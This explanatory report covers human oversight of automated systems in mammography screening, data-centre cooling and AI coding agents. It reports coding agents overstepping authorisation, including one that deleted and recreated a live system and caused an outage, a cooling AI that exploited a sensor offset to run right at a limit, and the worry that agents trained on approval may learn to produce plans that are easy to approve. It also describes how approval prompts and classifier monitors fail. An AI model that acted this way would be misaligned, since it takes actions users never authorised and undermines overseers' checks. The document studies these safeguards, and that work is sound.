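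The radiologists' remaining work would also have been harder. Mammograms labelled normal took an average of 39 seconds to read and the others took 67, so removing the 59% labelled normal would have saved about 46% of the reading time. A manager who cut staff by 59% would leave the remaining radiologists with too little time per mammogram, and their error rate would probably rise.

The opposite problem can occur when a single reader knows that the software has rated an image low-risk. The reader may look less carefully and catch fewer errors. In the earlier example, suppose a careless review leaves the 3% chance of error unchanged. Reviewing then costs 5 + 30 = 35, compared with 30 for automation, so automation is the better choice under the rule. But it might be better to fix the review, since a careful one would cost only 15.

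### Sampling the images nobody reads

Disagreements between radiologists and the software alert a programme to possible errors. If the software clears an image alone, the programme won't find out about a missed cancer until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening. A programme that automates cases should therefore have people read a random sample of them, without telling the readers that the software has cleared the images.

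Having radiologists read a small random sample of the mammograms that AI clears can reveal a large increase in missed cancers, but not a modest one. Suppose a programme clears 60,000 mammograms a year and radiologists read 5% of them, or 3,000. At the rate in PRAIM's AI group, the sample would contain 0.4 cancers on average, so in most years the radiologists would find none. If the software missed ten times as many, the sample would contain about four, and the chance of finding at least one would be 98%. Detecting a doubling would take about 60,000 readings, which is as many as the programme had hoped to avoid.

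The programme can find more cancers with the same 3,000 readings by taking most of them from images that only just qualified for clearance. Suppose the 60,000 cleared images contain eight cancers, six of them among the 10,000 images nearest the threshold. Reading 2,500 of those and 500 of the others would find about 1.5 cancers on average instead of 0.4. To estimate the total, the programme would count each cancer found near the threshold as four, because it read a quarter of those images. It still needs to sample the others, because the software can miss a cancer even when the image's score is far from the threshold.

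Other checks can catch problems that sampling misses. As with the heart-sound system, the programme can run images with known diagnoses through the software every night. It can also use cancer registries to find interval cancers, though about two years late. The overall cancer detection rate is less useful because it varies too much by chance. A site that screens 20,000 women a year might expect 134 cancers, but chance could move that number by more than 20 either way, so a dozen extra misses would not stand out.

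### Clearing mammograms with no radiologist

No screening programme seems to let AI clear mammograms alone in routine use yet, but a product is now certified to do so in Europe. In October 2025 Vara received a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device in the EU, for software that replaces one of two readers. In September 2026 it received another for "autonomous triage", in which the software reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the second mark covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, and national guidelines will determine whether programmes can use the software this way. Vara does not expect them to adopt it immediately.

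Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, which tracks changes in equipment, daily performance signals, recalls and cancer detection at each site. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the AI Act requires, interpreting the requirement to mean that people oversee the system as a whole instead of each decision. That could work well, but only if the monitoring includes some direct check of the cleared images.

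The Next Web points out that PRAIM, the main study Vara cites, did not test this use. Radiologists in PRAIM read every mammogram, but Eisemann and colleagues simulated clearing the normal ones automatically. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with a 15% lower recall rate. The simulation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms just as well.

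*Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) summarises a Danish simulation that used the mammograms of 114,421 women. When AI read every mammogram alone, set to find as many cancers as the radiologists, it produced 5,825 false positives, while the radiologists had 2,107. The results were much better when AI alone handled the lowest-risk women, recalled the very highest-risk ones directly and left the rest to two radiologists. Compared with radiologists alone, false positives fell by a quarter and sensitivity fell from 70.8% to 69.7%, or about 12 fewer cancers found out of 1,118.

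The most direct evidence comes from Córdoba in Spain, where Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a strategy in which radiologists don't read low-risk mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms under this strategy. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate rose by roughly the same amount. Radiologists presumably found the extra cancers in the mammograms they still read with AI support, so the higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers were in the unread ones.

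Programmes that already use AI routinely have been more cautious. The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI as one of two readers for low-risk women since November 2021. BreastScreen NSW in Australia is replacing one of its two initial readers with software for all first-time screenings, according to *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026). England started a three-year trial of AI-assisted screening in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

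The Danish programme gives some idea of what the last human reader contributes. In just over a year, radiologists reading alone found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk mammograms, or one per 3,800 readings. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which was available to the radiologists but not to the AI. Vara's software uses earlier mammograms when available, so it might have caught some of these. A programme could measure how many cancers automatic clearance would miss by randomly assigning women whose mammograms the software classifies as normal to one reader or none, then comparing the two groups' interval cancers over the next two years.

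## Google's move from recommended to automatic data-centre cooling

Google went from software that suggested data-centre cooling settings in 2016 to software that changed them by itself in 2018. One reason it could do this is that a bad cooling decision usually shows up on a meter or thermometer within minutes. By contrast, when software wrongly clears a mammogram, the mistake may not be discovered for two years.

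The servers in a data centre turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Water carries the heat to chillers (large refrigerators) and cooling towers, which release it outdoors. Operators choose how many of these cooling machines run and set their targets, called setpoints, such as a water temperature. Ordinary control software then adjusts valves and motors to reach those targets.

### Suggestions that operators carried out by hand

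*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first system, which Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a site would run. Other networks predicted the site's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a suggested change would keep it within its operating limits. Operators decided whether to follow each suggestion and made the changes themselves.

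Google's data-centre operators learned from the AI system to spread the cooling over more machines. They also learned to reduce the flow of water where engineers would normally have increased it, Gao told Trellis in *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*.

Such lessons are hard to turn into fixed rules. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) found that two chillers used more power than one when a building needed little cooling, but less when it needed a lot. The best choice also depends on the weather and the condition of the equipment.

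*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the suggestions took too much effort and supervision to implement, and asked whether they could get similar savings without carrying them out by hand.

The automatic version makes a new choice every five minutes, or 288 a day. Half as many alarms a day are enough to fill a control-room operator's time. Google could have automated only the execution and kept a person to approve each change, but someone who approves 288 changes a day is unlikely to examine many of them.

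### The five-minute loop

Every five minutes, the 2018 system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to software in the cloud. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software removes actions that would break a safety limit or whose effects are too uncertain, then picks the remaining one that should use the least energy. The data centre's local controller checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

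Gamble and Gao don't explain how the software measures uncertainty, but Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe a similar algorithm in detail. The algorithm uses ten neural networks that start from different random values. If their predictions differ widely, it treats the prediction as uncertain and adds the spread (one standard deviation) to the average.

In this invented example, the water must not exceed 45°F, about 7°C.

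| Action | Predicted power, plus spread | Predicted temperature, plus spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 + 10 = 510 kW | 44.0 + 0.4 = 44.4°F | Chosen |
| B | 480 + 10 = 490 kW | 44.8 + 0.5 = 45.3°F | Removed, too close to the limit |
| C | 490 + 40 = 530 kW | 43.5 + 0.5 = 44.0°F | Allowed, but its power use is too uncertain |

B and C both have lower predicted power use than A, so the software gives up some possible savings for safety and predictability. In Luo's version, 5% of the time the software instead favours promising actions with uncertain results, so that it can learn from them. Even then, it chooses only among actions within the limits.

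### Google's eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Remove actions in which the software has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the site in contact, presumably so that a lost connection is noticed quickly |
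| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes to the equipment during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the cooling in the ordinary way when AI control is off |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time, with priority over the AI's actions |

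The second check can catch a faulty instruction from the cloud, and it lets the people who run the site set the final limits. The backup rules are arguably the most important safeguard, because they let an operator who distrusts the AI switch it off without having to run the plant by hand.

In Luo's trials, the AI could take control only after an operator at the site flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action, and the researchers or the building-management company could also turn it off. After a manual shutdown, someone had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume control. It makes sense for the AI to be easier to turn off than on, since returning to ordinary control only uses some extra electricity.

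### What the savings figures measure

Evans and Gao reported that the 2016 system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. They tested it at a working data centre by turning the suggestions on and off, and published a graph of a typical day.

They also reported a 15% reduction in "PUE overhead". Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and the overhead is the part above 1. If the computing equipment uses 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, including 4.5 for cooling, the PUE is 1.12. Cutting cooling energy by 40% would save 1.8 units, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the building's total.

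In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), an MIT Technology Review article, the energy expert Jonathan Koomey puts cooling at around 10% of a data centre's energy use. A 40% cut in cooling energy would then save about 4% of the total. Cooling's share would be larger at a less efficient site.

Gamble and Gao reported that the automatic system's energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They measured the power needed for each ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat removed) and compared it with performance before AI control. This measure accounts for changes in the amount of cooling, but not fully for changes in weather or equipment. Their graph shows a twelve-month average, but automatic control had not been running for a full year, so the season may have affected the result. One operator praised the AI's use of winter conditions.

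The 40% and 30% figures use different measures and comparisons, so the fall between them doesn't show that automatic control worked less well. Google had also deliberately given the automatic system narrower limits, which reduced its savings somewhat. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), other researchers criticised the 40% claim partly because it was not reproducible.

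### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues ran better-controlled trials with Trane, a building-management company. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions, to control cooling at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Each trial lasted three months, and the AI and Trane's ordinary controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so savings might be larger in a typical building.

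The AI saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were near full capacity and it had fewer choices. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings might be smaller in a hot season. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats the trials as two field experiments, which are not evidence of a lasting rollout.

### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

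Several large operators now use automatic cooling, though public information about it is patchy. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025) reports that Google's system still adjusts chillers, pumps and airflow by itself every five minutes, but Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that operators review and carry out the system's recommendations. The magazine's account matches the 2016 system and conflicts with Google's 2018 announcement, so it may be out of date, but Google may also use different arrangements at different sites.

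Talib also describes Meta using AI to adjust water temperatures and coordinate chillers and pumps, and Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre saving 11% to 15% of costs. Newer designs add tests before the software acts. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test each action on a digital twin, a simulation continually updated with readings from the real plant. An expert can then approve the action, change it or choose a more conservative one. This review is optional, which seems wise because reviewing every action would bring back the work that Google's operators wanted to avoid. Zhang, Yan and colleagues report energy savings of up to 4.09% in case studies on a real data centre's cooling system.

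*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes running the software in "shadow mode" before giving it live control. In this mode, the software makes decisions from live readings, but nobody carries them out. Operators can look for strange decisions without risk, but they can't measure the savings because the plant never responds to the decisions.

Most operators remain wary of letting AI control equipment settings. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues), 71% would trust a suitably trained AI to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, but only 31% would let it choose settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, expects operators to prefer systems that only give advice in the short term, although these can't save as much energy as automatic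 control.

Their caution may be reasonable. Suppose a small site spends $200,000 a year on electricity for cooling and AI saves 10%, or $20,000. If a serious outage costs $1 million, one extra outage every 50 years would cancel the savings, and no three-month trial could rule that out. A site that spends $5 million would save $500,000, so the AI would have to cause an outage every two years to cancel the savings. Large companies can also test a system at one site and reuse it at many others.

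Sharing results would help smaller operators, but Donnellan and colleagues found that companies with experience of such systems are reluctant to give away an advantage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve.

### Why automatic control was defensible here

Cooling has a goal that a meter can measure, and most actions take effect quickly. If a new pump speed uses too much power, the software can change it five minutes later. Screening programmes and child-welfare agencies lack this quick, measurable feedback, and their mistakes are much harder to undo.

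Luo and colleagues used different methods to control different actions. Their learned model looked only 15 minutes ahead, but to protect the chillers, the plant could switch them on and off at most once every two hours, so the researchers wrote separate rules for how many should run. They left chiller rotation to the existing system because the effects of rotation played out over weeks. Other operators could likewise start by automating the actions whose results appear soonest.

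Cooling also has a fairly safe fallback, because too much of it wastes electricity, while too little can shut down servers. The software company Vigilent told Uptime Institute that its AI controls, in use since 2008, had never caused an outage, and credited safeguards that switch to full cooling if something goes wrong.

Finally, engineers could write down many of the limits in advance, though this was difficult. Luo's system had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. Building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to define every such situation mathematically. Some limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade things the ordinary controller did routinely, and the researchers had to work with Trane to relax them.

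Google also had the advantage that its operators had used the earlier system's suggestions for about two years. Joe Kava, who ran its data centres, told MIT Technology Review that managers trusted that system. Their trust was based on results from real plants, where they had carried out its suggestions.

### What the operator's job became

Google's operators stopped approving individual changes and became responsible for the limits on the software's automated decisions. They could also watch the system, see its confidence in a change, and intervene if it seemed to be doing something wrong.

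This is the monitoring job that Bainbridge criticised, but the backup rules make it less demanding. If the AI fails, the ordinary controller takes over, so the operator doesn't have to run the pumps by hand in an emergency. Operators may still lose practice at manual control, which would matter if the ordinary controller failed too.

It is hard to know when to intervene because the AI's best actions can look like mistakes. Stopping every reduction in water flow would have prevented some of the savings, but operators who get used to accepting surprising actions might let a real error through. Gamble and Gao give no figures on how often operators took over or how often they were right to do so.

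The backup controller also needs upkeep, because its rules may no longer suit the plant if the AI runs it for five years while engineers replace pumps and add servers. In Luo's trials the ordinary controller ran every other day, so any problem with it would have shown up quickly. A data centre could run its backup for a day or two each month to test it, give operators practice in supervising it and provide a fresh comparison for the energy savings.

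### When a limit or a sensor is wrong

Most of the safeguards assume that the limits and sensor readings are right. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the water in a shared pipe was not allowed to exceed 45°F, but a sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The AI learned to set that chiller to 47°F so that the pipe's sensor would read 45°F.

They present this as a clever correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which is right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. If the pipe's sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F, which was over the limit.

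| Controller | Reading in the pipe | True temperature if the sensor reads 2°F low |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller that aims for 42°F | 42°F | 44°F |
| AI that aims for the 45°F limit | 45°F | 47°F |

An ordinary controller with a cautious setpoint would stay within the limit despite the faulty sensor. Software that saves energy by running close to the limit uses up that safety margin. A two-degree error may do little harm in a shopping centre, but a larger one could matter a great deal in a room full of servers.

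If both checks used the same sensor and it wrongly read 45°F, the second check wouldn't help. The monitoring software would detect no breach, and an operator would see 45°F on the screen. The ten neural networks might also agree closely, because they had all learned from the same readings.

Sensor faults are common enough to plan for. Luo and colleagues found readings that were missing, stuck, physically impossible or in the wrong units. Automatic checks caught many of these, but the researchers found others only by watching the AI closely or after it had lost control of the plant. By contrast, more than 90% of operators in Uptime Institute's 2026 survey were at least mostly confident in their data.

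A data centre could check the cooling system's readings against those from thermometers that neither controller uses, and send an engineer when they differ. The software could also report any correction it has learned, such as the extra 2°F, instead of silently working around a possible fault. Until someone finds the cause, the AI should stay further from the limit.

A missing limit is harder to detect. If nobody had written down the two-hour rule for chillers, the AI might have worn them out by switching them on and off every few minutes to save electricity, while the energy meter showed an improvement. Shadow mode could help, because managers are better at judging particular situations than at listing rules. They could review a few hundred of the AI's proposed actions before it takes control, pick out those they would refuse, and turn their reasons into limits.

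## Approval requests in AI coding agents

Google's engineers could write down many of the limits on their cooling software because a plant has a fixed set of pumps, chillers and setpoints. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a developer, can do almost anything a person can do at a keyboard, so nobody can list all its possible mistakes in advance. As a safeguard, coding agents commonly ask the developer for approval before they act. Anthropic and OpenAI now also let a second AI model answer many of these requests.

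### What the agent does and when it asks

If a developer types "fix the failing login test", the agent might read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four instructions from the user, and each led to around ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

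Claude Code reads files without asking, because reading a file changes nothing. By default, it originally asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A command can delete files or reach the network, for example to download a package or upload code. Each request is at level 5 of the automation scale, because the agent suggests an action and carries it out only if the developer approves.

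Developers also review the finished code, but that is a separate check, since a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and get more requests.

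### Approval and interruption rates

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work after one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

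Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a developer who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing a request, while one who lets it run has to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if developers made no more corrections in total. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

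### What a 97% approval rate can hide

The approval rate alone can't show whether people read the requests. In a hypothetical example, two developers each get 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Reads every request | Refuses 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 9 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 on average |
| Harmless requests refused | 21 of 990 | 29.7 of 990 on average |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

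To tell these developers apart, a company needs to know how many requests are dangerous and how often developers refuse the dangerous ones. Security experts could estimate the number of dangerous requests by examining a random sample of past requests. The refusal rate is harder to measure because dangerous requests are rare, so the company would probably have to plant some. It could also check whether developers take longer over complicated commands than over routine ones.

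Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a request to run the tests, and users who reject a plan may only want it changed.

Some people approve dangerous requests because they can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the request was uninformative in 31. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains, so reading the request more carefully wouldn't help much.

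In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Someone who has approved the same command 50 times may have stopped reading it without gaining more trust in the agent.

### The planted command

Anthropic used a seeded test case to measure attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

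| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the AI check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the AI check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, the coding version of alert fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may simply have been the fastest clickers.

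Duolingo's proctors did much better, rejecting at least half of the fake flags. But reviewing was the proctors' job, whereas the testers were trying to code. The testers also weren't risking their own code or data, so developers at work might be more careful. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to suggest that inattention explains much of the 97%. Most requests are probably harmless too, which is one reason people stop reading them.

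### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic introduced the AI check as "auto mode" in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software allows actions that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web access, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them.

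The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter, tuned to block too much rather than too little, would on its own block 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The model then reasons about only those actions, which reduces the share blocked to 0.4%, or about 40. The second step also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

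In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the code's earlier history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision. The same precaution would have helped in Everett's trial, where the AI drifted towards the physician's answer after seeing it.

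When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns decisions to the user. This is a form of deferral, although the user never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

A 17% miss rate is a large improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Making auto mode the default is sensible if such careful users are rare, as the planted command suggests they are.

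Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, an AI graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer.

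OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. In its Auto-review mode, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to approve requests to go beyond Codex's normal limits, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

### Four designs compared

A product can also ask the developer to approve a plan, or let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples of both. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Codex can run commands inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when a command would reach outside it.

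| Design | Cost in attention | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Dozens or hundreds of interruptions a day | Approvals by habit, and harmless-looking steps that add up to harm |
| Approve a plan | One longer decision per task | Departures from the plan, and harmful details it doesn't mention |
| Act freely in a sandbox | Setting up the limits, then a few requests at the boundary | Bad code, damage to anything inside, and careless approvals at the boundary |
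| Second model approves routine actions | Occasional referrals | Dangerous actions that the model allows, and needless blocks |

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon and needs approval for 100 of them. Reading each request for 15 seconds takes only 25 minutes, but it interrupts the developer 100 times, and the developer can still miss the overall direction. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* discusses an agent that deleted and recreated a live system to fix a specific problem, causing a 13-hour outage. The article points out that a user could approve 47 steps in a row without seeing where they lead.

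Approving a plan deals with that problem better, because the developer can object to the whole approach before the agent starts. It works less well if the plan is to reset the test database but the agent connects to the wrong one.

A sandbox offers the strongest protection against this kind of mistake, since an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it even if someone approves the deletion. But it takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Developers who find this tedious may give the agent so much access that the sandbox protects very little.

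Companies can combine these designs. A sensible arrangement would be to have a person approve the plan, run the work in a sandbox, let a second model handle routine requests to go outside it, and ask a person about actions that can't be undone. Such actions seem to be rare, as Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million actions on Anthropic's public interface as irreversible. If that rate held for the afternoon's 200 actions, the developer would get one or two requests instead of 100. The software would still have to recognise those actions, which is hard when it's unclear what a script does.

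When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or changes that people can reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends showing in each approval request whether the user can undo the action.

### Code review at twice the volume

Removing permission requests speeds up the agent, but somebody may still have to review the code. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues check before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests.

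By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The pull requests were also larger, so developers had not reached the target simply by splitting up their work. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, and they attribute the rest of the increase to company-wide changes.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests that the company handled before the increase.

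| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Reversals per developer still rose about 1.4-fold, and users are affected by the total number of faults. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. The reversal rate also doesn't capture outages or code that becomes hard to maintain.

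The company could learn more by randomly assigning low-risk pull requests to human or automated review and comparing faults in the two groups over the next year. It could also have experienced developers recheck a sample of the pull requests that colleagues approved without comment.

Human review has also become less common in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other large organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was already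 only about 50% for this group in early 2024, so AI agents don't fully explain why the group's rate is lower.

AI reviewers help with the volume, but somebody has to check their comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

### The argument that agents weaken oversight

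In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking a fast stream of actions, so they start approving by habit. Over time they become less familiar with the code and practise less, which makes mistakes harder to spot. If developers then train agents on user approval, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

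The evidence is good for the first step but much thinner for lasting loss of skill, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Programmers did, however, learn less about a new library when they had AI help. The training loop is a reasonable concern, but Mitchell and colleagues raise it as a possibility without demonstrating it.

One proposed remedy is for users to record their own view of what an agent should do before it runs. The software could also require explicit verification before consequential actions and group related changes for review. Employers could plant known errors, watch for reviews that get faster as the work gets harder, enforce breaks, rotate staff and schedule regular work without AI. They should also avoid rewarding people for the volume of their output, and separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval.

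Separating those roles addresses a weakness that better screens can't fix. The developer who approves an agent's command usually wants the task finished, and each refusal delays it. There is also good support for planting errors, which revealed problems at Duolingo and Anthropic that approval rates had hidden. The case for having reviewers record their own view first is weaker, because experiments on cognitive forcing have had mixed results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

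One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them.

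### Amazon's case for technical limits

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that keeping a person in the loop is not always the best safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) also reports him saying that people who approve agents' actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He wants automated limits, narrow permissions and complete records, with a named person responsible for whatever their agent does.

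Amazon's published position calls for more human approval than the interview suggests. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says security should start with fixed controls outside the agent that determine which tools and data it can reach. Instructions to the model are not enough, because it may not follow them reliably. People should still make the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as changing valuable live data or moving money. AWS argues that requiring approval for everything else makes approval reflexive and shifts liability to reviewers who are bound to fail.

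AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends that people reviewing a coding agent's work concentrate on the specification, a written statement of what must and must not change, instead of every line of code. Automatic tests and security scans then check the code, preferably along with an AI model other than the one that wrote it. But AWS still wants people to approve most pull requests, which would be hard to sustain at the volume He and colleagues observed.

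Amazon sells both AI agents and the tools that restrict them, so the argument suits its business, but it is largely right about routine actions. A firm limit works as well on the hundredth request as on the first, while Anthropic's testers got worse as the requests accumulated. However, a limit can't determine whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits and automatic checks, so the disagreement is over how much to invest in the person who makes the remaining decisions.

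AWS's plan for giving agents more freedom also depends on that person. AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the human decided and what happened, then relaxing approval for a type of operation once the record shows sustained agreement. As at Duolingo, though, high agreement may only mean that reviewers approve almost everything. Outcomes may eventually reveal some of the mistakes they let through, but before relaxing approval, a company can plant a few wrong proposals to check whether its reviewers are paying attention.
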